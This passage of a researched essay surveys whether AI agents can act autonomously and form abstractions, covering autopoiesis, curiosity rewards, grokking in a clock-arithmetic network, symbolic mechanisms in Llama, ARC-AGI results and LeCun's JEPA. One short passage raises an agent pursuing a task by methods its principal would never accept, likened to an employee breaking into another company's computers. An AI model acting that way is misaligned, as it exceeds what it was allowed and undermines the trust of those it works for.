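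The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. He admired one low-level trick from GPT-5.5. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, and two of the main ones said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Choosing what to try takes a lot of effort for both people and agents, even when they can test each idea by timing the result.

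### Agents with nothing to do

In all these cases, somebody gave the agent a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents with no assigned task and no human intervention. Its harness ran each model in a continuous loop, saved memory from one cycle to the next, and fed the agent's comments on its own activity back to it.

The agents fell into one of three patterns, which were fairly consistent across models and runs. Some planned and built projects, some investigated their own methods of working, and others turned to philosophy. The researchers also had models assess this behaviour in themselves and in other models, and found biases that varied from one model to another. Anthropic's index also relies on the company's models to rate the work, so it calls for some caution too.

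Amiri Golilarz and colleagues claimed that AI systems don't act unless someone instructs them. This experiment is a counterexample to that claim taken literally, because agents without a task found things to do and in some cases organised a project around them. However, the loop kept prompting the model for more text, so doing nothing was never really an option. A person who had to write a diary entry every hour in an empty room would also end up starting projects or philosophising. Agents left alone would give stronger evidence of self-direction if they dropped a bad project for a better one, or produced something that people wanted, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure this.

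In 2026 tests that did have a task, agents also pursued subgoals that nobody had assigned to them. This is evidence that they can do more than follow steps somebody else has laid out. An agent that sets itself an intermediate goal, and keeps working towards it through a long series of obstacles, is directing part of its own work. The subgoals seem mostly to have served the assigned task, so they are better evidence that agents can choose how to do a task than that they have goals of their own.

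To choose its methods well, an agent also has to recognise which ones the person who set the task would never accept. An employee who broke into another company's computers to finish an assignment would show plenty of initiative, but her manager wouldn't trust her with more freedom.

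## Does autonomous cognition require goals of one's own and a living body?

An agent that chooses its own methods is still pursuing a goal that someone else set. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think this will be true of every AI system built on today's principles, however capable it becomes. In their view, a system has goals of its own only if it keeps itself in existence, as living things do, and anything else can only imitate autonomous cognition. Under this strictest form of the lower limit, a bacterium would qualify but no language model could.

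### A system that makes itself

In the 1960s the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana set out to define living things by how they are organised. With his student Francisco Varela he developed the concept of autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, and those parts keep the production going. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), first published in Spanish in 1972, treated autonomy as the central feature of living organisation.

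A cell is the standard example of an autopoietic system, one that produces and maintains itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane that keeps in the chemicals the metabolism needs. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a glossary of the theory's terms, calls a system allopoietic if its operation results in something other than its own maintenance. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars. A language model also fits this description, since it produces text while people make its chips, train its weights and pay for its electricity.

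The definition of autopoiesis doesn't mention carbon or DNA. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer simulation in *Autopoiesis* (1974). A catalyst on a grid turned raw material into links, which joined into a chain around the catalyst. When links decayed, new ones filled the gaps. However, according to the online *Tutorial* on autopoiesis, only a system that produces itself in physical space counts as living.

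### From staying alive to caring about something

Enactivists, who think that minds arise from living bodies acting on their surroundings, take the idea further. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium would fall apart if it stopped rebuilding itself. Sugar helps it keep going and poison damages it, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever an observer thinks. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) conclude that true motivation can come only from this kind of fragility.

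Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for an autonomous agent. It must sustain itself, its norms must come from doing so, and it must be the source of its own behaviour. A patient cared for by a nurse benefits but doesn't meet the third condition, because the patient hasn't acted. They conclude that ChatGPT does not meet the first two conditions, because people maintain it and choose the error that training reduces. They think it only partly meets the third, because it responds to prompts, though they accept that memory and tools bring it closer.

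The bacterium makes it easier to see how something could be good or bad for a creature without a mind. But people have goals that do nothing for their survival, and some starve themselves for a cause. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a person is also a network of habits, which keeps itself going through what the person does. For example, somebody who identifies as a philosopher wants to write good philosophy. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for a living body. If habits that sustain one another can produce goals, we need a further argument to show that those habits must belong to something alive. An AI agent might have similar habits if its notes shaped its work for years and its work shaped its later notes.

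### Why nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, claim that algorithms lack a particular ability, which is finding new uses for things. They rely on the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with a goal. A step, for example, affords climbing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

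1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, often by improvising with whatever is at hand.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it also opens paint tins, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows.
3. One use doesn't follow logically from another. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners, and nothing about paperweights implies coconuts.
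4. An algorithm can only draw out the consequences of categories and rules that its designers supplied, openly or implicitly.
5. To notice which properties of an object are relevant, a system has to want something, and only self-maintaining systems want anything.

They conclude that organisms can do things that no algorithm can, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible with current, algorithmic methods.

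They admit that a planning program could discover the coconut trick if it were told that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say the programmer would then have already put the discovery into the premises.

The lack of a complete list doesn't prove that no algorithm can find a new use. People find new uses without such a list, by noticing the corner and trying it. Similarly, language models can process sentences that nobody has written before, even though nobody can list every English sentence.

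The claim that algorithms only deduce is also misleading. Each step a computer takes follows from its program and input, but its conclusions about the world can go beyond what it was given. Weather software follows fixed rules, yet its forecasts sometimes turn out wrong. Similarly, a network that had learned about rocks and hammers could guess that a heavy metal corner would break a shell.

Roli and colleagues expect that some will cite deep learning against them. They reply that the training set-up determines which variables a network can relate to one another, and that its designers choose what counts as improvement. The limit on variables doesn't seem serious, because a network that receives pixels can represent new uses of anything a camera can record. The designers' choice of what to reward matters more, but it affects whether the system has its own goals, not whether it can discover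 anything.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. They mean that an organism builds its present structure out of its earlier structure, which involves more than storing information. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* overlooks this in replying that the claim is just an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have in their weights and context. But Roli and colleagues need to show that discovering a new use for an engine block depends on that kind of history, and their examples don't show this.

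### A robot with a coconut

A program that runs entirely on its own data can't find out facts about the world that those data neither contain nor imply. A robot can, because it gets information from its surroundings that its programmers never had. Roli and colleagues think their argument applies to robots too.

They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block as a tool. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it can't know that these properties matter and that the block's sliding to the left doesn't. If opening the coconut takes several such discoveries, and nothing signals progress along the way, the robot can succeed only by luck.

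The argument is now that the search would take too long, not that the robot can't find the solution. How long it takes depends on what the robot already knows. A robot that had broken other things against hard edges would probably try the block early. The crows and chimpanzees that Roli and colleagues cite as good improvisers also start with inherited tendencies and past experience. So the argument for impossibility applies at most to a closed program, but for a learning system connected to the world it becomes a testable prediction about speed.

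The ARC-AGI-3 results count somewhat against that prediction. Models from early 2026 failed almost all of the games, but by September GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's memory features, usually finished a level in fewer moves than the typical person who completed it. However, the games have a fixed set of moves. Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) contrasts "small worlds" like these games, where every problem is well defined, with the "large world" of organisms, where information is scarce or misleading and a creature first has to work out what its problem is. A kitchen with an unfamiliar tool would test the prediction better than the games do.

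### Is imitating a goal the same as having one?

Jaeger proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". One of his reasons is that computers separate software from hardware, so someone can erase a program and reload it later, and it will work just as well. Cells have no such separation, because genes contain the instructions for the enzymes that read and copy them. A cell also has to work constantly to survive, whereas a program can sit unused on a disk without harm. Jaeger accepts that software can simulate self-production, but he thinks the simulation would be incomplete and would still depend on people to connect it to the physical world.

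Whether an imitation counts as the real thing depends on what is being imitated. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a chess program does play chess. Functionalists think minds are like chess in this respect, because they define beliefs and goals by what they do, whatever they are made of. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that people can play chess on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Anything can be a pawn if it plays the part of one. Similarly, a functionalist could say that a system has a goal if it chooses actions that lead to some outcome, changes them when they fail and stops once it succeeds. An agent converting a warehouse's ledgers could meet that standard, even though somebody else assigned the job.

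Functionalism doesn't establish that any existing network has the organisation a mind needs. It is also partly compatible with the biologists' view. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, describe a tradition that studies living systems mainly through their organisation, and Jaeger says that agency is a matter of organisation. Both sides could accept a silicon creature that built and repaired itself. They disagree about whether a system must produce itself to have goals, which Jaeger largely settles through his definition of agency.

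### Where an organism's goals come from

Bacteria seek sugar because ancestors that swam towards food left more descendants, not because any bacterium chose that goal. Jaeger agrees that goal-directed behaviour often comes from natural selection. If an AI system's goals aren't its own because an outside process produced them, then a bacterium's goals don't seem to be its own either.

Jaeger can reply that evolution has no purposes, and that the bacterium's behaviour keeps the bacterium alive, whereas an algorithm serves its users. This is a real difference, but it concerns who benefits. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder benefits the hive, yet its behaviour is still its own. The origin of a goal is also a poor guide to whose goal it is now, since a girl whose parents made her practise the piano may grow up wanting to play for herself.

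*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes autonomy as self-regulation from autonomy as self-government. A single-celled organism such as a bacterium regulates and maintains itself but does not govern itself, since its reaction to light seems to depend on the kind of organism it is, not on what it has learned as an individual. Humans can do both. An AI agent that revised its priorities after years of experience might have some self-government without maintaining itself at all.

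### Rewarding a machine for being surprised

Engineers can also try to build drives that don't depend on a particular task. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues suggest that future systems could use uncertainty, novelty and prediction error as internal drives. *From Text to Life* (2024) describes "autotelic" agents, which generate and choose their own goals, driven by curiosity, surprise or empowerment (roughly, how much they can influence what happens next).

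In reinforcement learning, this approach is known as intrinsic motivation. A simple version rewards the system when its predictions are wrong:

curiosity reward = c × (predicted next situation − actual next situation)²

The situation is a list of numbers that summarises what the system observes, and c sets how large the reward is for a given prediction error. If c is 0.5 and the system's only error is predicting 5 where the actual number is 8, the reward is 0.5 × 3² = 4.5. Once the system can predict the situation, the reward disappears, so the system has to go somewhere new to earn more.

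In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley used a reward like this to train a network on *Super Mario Bros.*, without giving it any points from the game. It learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no reward for staying alive. Pathak and colleagues suggested that dying early kept it in places it could already predict. Enactivists derive motives from the need to survive, but this network started with a motive to explore and learned to survive because that helped it explore.

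Curiosity of this kind can also go wrong. In later experiments, a television showing random pictures greatly slowed an agent's progress through a maze, because the agent could never predict which picture would appear when it changed the channel. A curious warehouse agent might investigate a blank ledger line because it couldn't predict whether the shelf was empty. Once it had checked, it would lose interest, and nothing in the reward would make it fix the ledger.

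Roli and colleagues say that even a reward with no particular task is a choice imposed from outside. Engineers chose the curiosity reward in Pathak's system, but they didn't choose dodging enemies as a goal. Evolution likewise gave children curiosity without specifying which toys they would take apart. The system is far less flexible than a child, but it shows that a trained network can pursue aims that nobody spelled out.

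### Which disagreements could an experiment settle?

Agency may also come in degrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from the idea that an agent would change its behaviour if it knew that its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its "heat" signal turns on the cooling. An ordinary thermostat would keep making a cold room colder, while a learning system could discover the change and reverse its signals. The paper grades agents on how they generate actions, how well they model outcomes and how they adapt, and a system can score high on one scale and low on another. At the top of these scales, an agent can seek information, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and reflect on how it adapts.

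Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that measuring agency requires first deciding where the system ends, what counts as causing an action, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has a "goal" if the definition is loose enough. The choice of boundary matters for AI too, because a model's weights don't maintain themselves, while a company, including its staff, computers and models, does to some extent. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also suggest that some may predict behaviour better than others.

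Some of the disagreements are empirical. Experimenters could give a robot a goal and some unfamiliar objects, then compare the number of attempts it needs with the number that random search and a person need. They could also test whether fragility matters by making some agents earn the money for their own computing and comparing them with otherwise identical agents whose computing somebody else pays for. If the fragile agents handled unexpected problems much better, that would support part of the enactivists' case.

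No such result would settle whether a goal that came from a designer can be an agent's own, or whether a simulated cell really produces itself. The answers depend largely on what people mean by "own" and "produce". Roli and colleagues acknowledge that observation might not distinguish a good imitation of agency from the real thing, and they defend their account partly on the grounds that it explains more about organisms. It is even harder to settle whether anything matters to the system from its own point of view, because that isn't just a question about words and there is no agreed test for it. But the claim that only living things can be autonomous in this sense doesn't imply that an AI agent will fail any particular task.

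## Do trained networks form abstractions, and are they the ones people form?

An agent that sorts out a warehouse's ledgers needs the idea of an empty shelf, whether or not it chose the job, so the abstractions it can form limit what it can do. Researchers can test whether a network has learned a rule for adding zero by giving it new sums. They can also examine the numbers inside the network while it works, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes as it would if the network used that rule. They have done this thoroughly for small networks and in part for large ones, and have found abstractions in both, but not always the ones a person would use.

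### A network that adds on a clock

The best-understood case is a network that learned clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 makes 3, because the count starts again after 12. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do sums like this on a clock with 113 hours. They trained each network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, tested it on the rest, and then worked out from its weights how it got its answers.

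To find the time 7 hours after 8 o'clock, most people would add 8 and 7 and subtract 12. The network instead turned each number into an angle. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. They add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and a hand at 90° points to 3. This method doesn't require subtracting 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

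The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which on a clock are how far up and how far to the right the hand points. It combines two angles with a pair of formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 240° and 210°, these come to 0 and 1, so the combined hand points straight to the right, at 3. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined hand. The right answer, 3, scores 1. But 2 and 4 are only 30° away, so they score nearly as high, at 0.87.

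Using several hands that turn at different speeds solves this problem. Suppose a second hand moves 150° for every hour. On that hand, 2 and 4 each score −0.87, so each has a total of 0 across the two hands. The total for 3 is 2, and no other answer gets more than 1. The network that used a 113-hour clock had five speeds.

A pattern inside a network might have nothing to do with its answers, so Nanda and colleagues altered this one to see whether the answers changed. When they removed any one of the five speeds from the network's output, its errors increased greatly. When they removed everything except the five speeds, it did slightly better. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy didn't change. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a network of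 a different design, again with interventions on the weights. This suggests that the method suits the task and isn't specific to one architecture.

This network has formed an abstraction. It treats all pairs with the same total as the same position on a dial, including pairs it wasn't trained on. Mathematicians would recognise the method, but few people would come up with it when asked to add hours. The abstraction is also very narrow, because the network has inputs for exactly 113 numbers and can't add on a bigger clock.

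### Why the rule came late

After about 1,400 passes through its training pairs, the network had memorised them but still got most other pairs wrong. Its accuracy on those other pairs stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose quickly to almost 100 per cent at around 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and from the outside it looks like a sudden insight.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network learned the clock method gradually. At each stage of training, they deleted the five speeds and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had trained on. At first the deletion made no difference, because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it did more and more harm, so the network was coming to rely on the clock method even though its test results had hardly changed. Those results jumped only afterwards, while the network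 was losing its memorised answers.

The network had a reason to drop them because training also penalised large weights. Roughly, it reduced

error on the training pairs + penalty × sum of the squared weights

Memorised answers and the clock method both bring the error close to zero, but the clock method does so with smaller weights. Without the penalty on large weights, or a similar one, the networks never switched from memorising to the clock method. Aenugu suggested that people look for abstractions because working without them is tedious. Here a simple penalty on complexity had a similar effect on networks, which don't feel tedium.

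### Stand-ins for words

Language mostly lacks the tidy mathematical structure of clock arithmetic. Marcus, whose networks failed to copy odd numbers, argued that human abstraction needs symbols that can stand for anything, like the letters in algebra. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could tell apart syllable patterns such as ABA ("ga ti ga") and ABB ("ga ti ti"), even when the syllables were new.

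In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave similar patterns to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples, made of randomly chosen words or pieces of words, and the start of a third. The model completed the third correctly 95 per cent of the time. Since the words were arbitrary, it couldn't have relied on which words usually go together.

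Yang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the language model responsible and found three groups of attention heads, components that move information from one place in the text to another. Heads in the early layers mark each word by its role, as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers find the word with that role in the unfinished example and produce it.

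To check that the roles were real, the researchers compared prompts like "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but it is A in the first and B in the second. They copied the internal activity at that last word from one prompt into the other. The model's preference shifted towards the other rule's ending, although no word in its input had changed. They also switched off the heads they had identified, a few more at a time, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off other heads had the same effect only when nearly all of them were disabled.

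These roles aren't quite as abstract as letters in algebra, because the activity that marked a word as an A also carried some information about which word it was. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others, and they point out that people do too.

The result supports part of Marcus's position. Llama seems to need something like symbols for this task, as he would expect. But nobody built them in, whereas he had argued that a network would need built-in machinery for handling symbols.

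### Which rule a network picks up

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such symbols come from. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. To measure how far a network relied on abstract roles, they took the average activity at the word that settles which rule applies, for each rule, and swapped one average for the other:

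new activity = old activity − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the network uses roles, its answer should switch to the one that the other rule gives. The table shows how often this happened.

| What they varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words: 5% | 500 words: nearly 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

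The networks trained on only 200 examples hadn't learned the task. The networks trained on 100 words and two rules answered new prompts correctly, yet the swap still had little effect, because they were using statistics about particular words instead of roles. When Li and Webb kept training them long after their accuracy had levelled off, they switched to using roles, much as the clock network had stopped relying on memorised sums.

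In another experiment, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. Networks with a small vocabulary that had trained entirely on such words failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, but networks with a large vocabulary did not. The design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain layered network without attention heads learned to use roles, though it needed about twice as much training.

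This may help explain Marcus's experiment, in which the even numbers fitted two rules equally well and the networks learned the one that people wouldn't choose. More varied data can make the unwanted rule fail, so a network has to learn another. But people choose the intended rule even when both fit, and Li and Webb didn't show that a network would. Their networks also reproduced only the first of the three steps that Yang and colleagues found in Llama.

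### Concepts that a model could put into words

The patterns above are simple enough for researchers to know in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to identify the concepts a large model is using without knowing beforehand what they might be. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of outputting that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 varied texts to find which words the activity makes more likely in general, not just in one context. Researchers can use the method while the model is working on a task to list words that its current activity makes more likely, including words it may never output.

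When asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted as requested. Inside the model, the method picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When the model processed a protein's raw sequence, the method picked up words for the protein's biological function.

Interventions again give the best evidence that the model uses these representations. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another test, the researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Deleting the representations that this training had added undid most of the improvement.

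The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related evidence that some neurons in a model are active for several languages and others for only one. Switching off the shared neurons does disproportionate damage, and their share has grown from one generation of models to the next. We would expect this if models increasingly handled the English and Chinese versions of a question as the same question.

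Gurnee and colleagues' method can show that a model uses some of our concepts, but it is badly suited to finding one that we don't have. It labels everything with words from the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word. Most of what the model represents lies outside the part the method picks out. If somebody had applied it to a model before anyone had a word for zero, it might have turned up "nothing" or "empty", which aren't the same concept.

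### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Tests of behaviour can use harder problems, because they don't require examining the network's internals. The best known come from the ARC-AGI series, which led to the games of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet published the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair has a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out what changed and draw the "after" for a new grid.

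A simple puzzle in this style might show a grid with a small blue shape, a medium green one and a large red one, followed by a grid with only the red one left. In another pair of grids, a small green shape disappears and a large yellow one stays. Given a new grid, most people would keep the largest shape. They need only the idea of "largest" and the guess that it matters here.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on the context. For instance, a solver might have to keep the largest shape if the grid has a border and the smallest if it doesn't. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. The average tester scored about 60 per cent, so a perfect score is well above typical human performance, as it is with the games.

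In May 2025 the best model scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent in the table it published with GPT-6 Astra. That figure is the company's own, and developers have had plenty of time to train models on similar puzzles. Even so, it's no longer credible that trained networks can't infer an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas from a few examples. The test's designers expected every solver to have the individual ideas already, such as "largest" and "inside".

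### Right answers from unintended rules

A score records only whether the final grid is correct. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that Mitchell's group built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside" and "above". They judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designer intended, a different rule that fit the examples, or wrong.

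When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text, it solved about three-quarters of the puzzles, roughly as many as people did. But for more than a quarter of its correct answers, the rule it gave wasn't the intended one, compared with around a tenth for people. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they received the grids as pictures, and o3 solved fewer than a third even when it could write programs to help. Many of the rules it stated were still sound, so it often found the rule but drew the wrong grid. Scoring only the final answers therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rules from text and understated how well they found them from pictures.

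The puzzle about the largest shape shows how this can happen. In the text version, numbers stand for colours. If red and yellow happen to have higher numbers than the colours that disappear, "keep the shape with the highest number" fits both examples. A person looking at the picture wouldn't think of that rule, because red isn't higher than blue. The rule may give the right answer on the test grid, but it would fail if someone swapped the colours.

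This is some evidence that the abstractions of models and people differ even when their answers agree. But the explanations that models and people give may not describe what they actually did. Also, o3 was released in April 2025, when the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still in single figures. Newer models may rely on accidental rules less often, or they may only have become better at getting the grid right, and we can't tell which from their ARC scores.

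### Languages that nobody has spoken

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. The strong form of this criticism is that models only reproduce patterns in which words follow or appear near each other. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). They described the rules of each language in ordinary English, without examples of the desired output. They designed the languages so that the rules required writing things that almost never occur in real text.

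They ran GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model trained only to predict text, and Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning, collecting 50 outputs from each for every task. In one family of tasks, the prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, like "qw". The models had to write either a story in a new language built from these pairs or, with the same list still in the prompt, an ordinary English story. If the models merely echoed their prompts, the listed pairs should have been about equally common in both kinds of story. In GPT-4o's typical story in the new language, 57 per cent of the letter pairs came from the list, compared with 0.2 per cent in its English stories. The Llama model showed no reliable difference between the two.

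In other tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark the added verb with "-qw". When also instructed to make this verb unrelated in meaning, all the models used less closely related verbs, though some often left off the ending.

The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented languages. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the endings would change the meaning. The models had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All of them came closer to the right answer than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched it exactly. Another version used mostly digits and punctuation, and the prompt and the answer had no symbols in common. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

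Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. It is hard to see how counting which words go together could produce a correct translation between two languages that had never existed. The strong version of the claim that models merely parrot their training text therefore looks wrong, at least for the better models.

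However, the study is preliminary, has no human comparison, and used models well behind the leading ones of 2026. More importantly, the experimenters supplied every rule in words, which is like telling a model what a "schmister" is and asking who has one. This shows that a model can apply an abstraction described to it, which is very different from forming one itself. The sharp drop between letters and punctuation also suggests that the models' grasp of a rule still depended heavily on the characters used.

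### How far does the rule go?

Every test so far uses a limited number of cases, and any limited number of cases fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982 with an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, nothing they have done shows that they mean plus rather than quus. Kripke asked what then makes 125, and not 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. Rips and colleagues' thought experiment about Jan, a girl whose number words start again after nine, raises the same difficulty.

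Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that a good score on a fixed set of questions can't establish that a model has mastered a rule. They propose testing two abilities directly: abstraction, which they define as replacing particular values with variables to get a general formula, and recursion, which means applying a procedure to its own output as many times as necessary.

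For abstraction, they used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula for her income:

(a − b − c) × d

It then had to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, holds back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The right answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

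| Share of problems answered correctly | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the second problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Using its own formula | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Using its own formula, widest range of numbers | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models look equally good when they solve the problems directly, but there is a clear difference in the formulas they write. The last row is less informative than it looks. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the problems. With the original numbers, it reached the right answer for 181 of those, but with the widest range it did so for only 90. The formulas were the same, so the additional failures were errors in calculation. A person who writes the right formula but multiplies incorrectly has still understood the problem.

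The recursion test gave models a procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers, while most of the other models fell close to zero at much shorter lengths. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct set of steps. For the rest, it presumably added the numbers by its own method and produced faulty steps to go with the answer, as schoolchildren also do when a teacher insists on an unfamiliar method.

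Barman and colleagues conclude that models haven't really mastered abstraction or recursion. Their results show that, for the models they tested, correct answers are poor evidence of rule-following. But these were ten fairly small or older open models working without tools, and nobody gave the same tasks to people. The experimenters also supplied the variables, so the models didn't have to decide what to abstract from. A stronger model could write a short program for the addition and run it on numbers of any length. The program would then be following the rule, as Barman and colleagues might reply, but the model would have to put the rule in general form to write the program.

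Kripke's puzzle applies to people as well as machines, since everyone has done only a limited number of sums. His answer was that other people correct us when we go wrong. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test is graded against a fixed answer sheet, not corrected by a community. But a model in use receives corrections all the time, and whether it retains them is part of the earlier question about lasting learning.

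### LeCun's case for predicting less

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks language models form abstractions in the wrong way. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he says that a model that learns by predicting its data has to predict every detail. This works for text, where a model can give a probability to each of a limited number of possible next words, but not for video, because nobody can list all the possible next frames or predict how every leaf on a tree will move.

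LeCun says scientists get around such problems by leaving things out. Nobody can track every molecule in a tank of gas, but the law PV = nRT relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature very well without tracking any of them. Similarly, some planets seem to move backwards across the sky at times, which is baffling until one pictures the Earth and the planets orbiting the Sun and sees that the Earth sometimes overtakes them.

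He proposes to train networks to do likewise, with a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). An encoder turns what the system observes into a shorter summary, and a predictor forecasts the next summary instead of the next image. In simplified form, training reduces

(predicted summary of what comes next − actual summary of what comes next)²

The encoder learns at the same time as the predictor, so it can drop whatever the predictor can't forecast. But if the encoder gives the summary "7" for every scene, the predictor can always be right by predicting "7", and the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. The hard part of building such a system is making the summaries keep as much information as possible while still being predictable.

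LeCun holds a version of the moderate claim, that the problem lies in the current approach to deep learning. He doesn't claim that neural networks can't form abstractions. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, and JEPA is itself a kind of deep learning.

His argument is persuasive for video, but he concedes that predicting every detail is less of a problem in language. Language models receive most of mathematics as text and symbols, so his objection is weakest in the field where people most want to know whether AI can create new concepts. Also, a network that has to predict details in its output can still ignore them in its intermediate representations. The clock network learned about rotation although training required it to give exact answers, and Llama developed stand-ins for the particular words it had to predict.

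Rothschild (2026) gives a more general reason for caution in *The New Associationism*. He argues that systems as different as language models, image generators and game-playing programs all depend mainly on one kind of learning, in which feedback about errors gradually adjusts the system. Critics had long said that this kind of learning was too limited to explain much of human thought. The advances came when researchers found ways to recast new problems so that they supplied such feedback. On this view, JEPA's different target might well help with video, but past failures of the simpler method are weak evidence that that method can't go further.

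LeCun also says that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may meet. That is hard to reconcile with the leading models' success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, although those systems do more than the "pure" language models he means.

Another worry about his proposal is that something can be important even if it is unpredictable. A coin toss before a match is unpredictable, but it may decide which team bats first. In the old ledgers, perhaps nothing on earlier pages would help a system predict whether a blank line means an empty shelf or a shelf that nobody counted. A system that discarded whatever it couldn't predict might discard that distinction, even though the whole job depends on it.

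## Is there an argument that a trained network cannot invent a concept?

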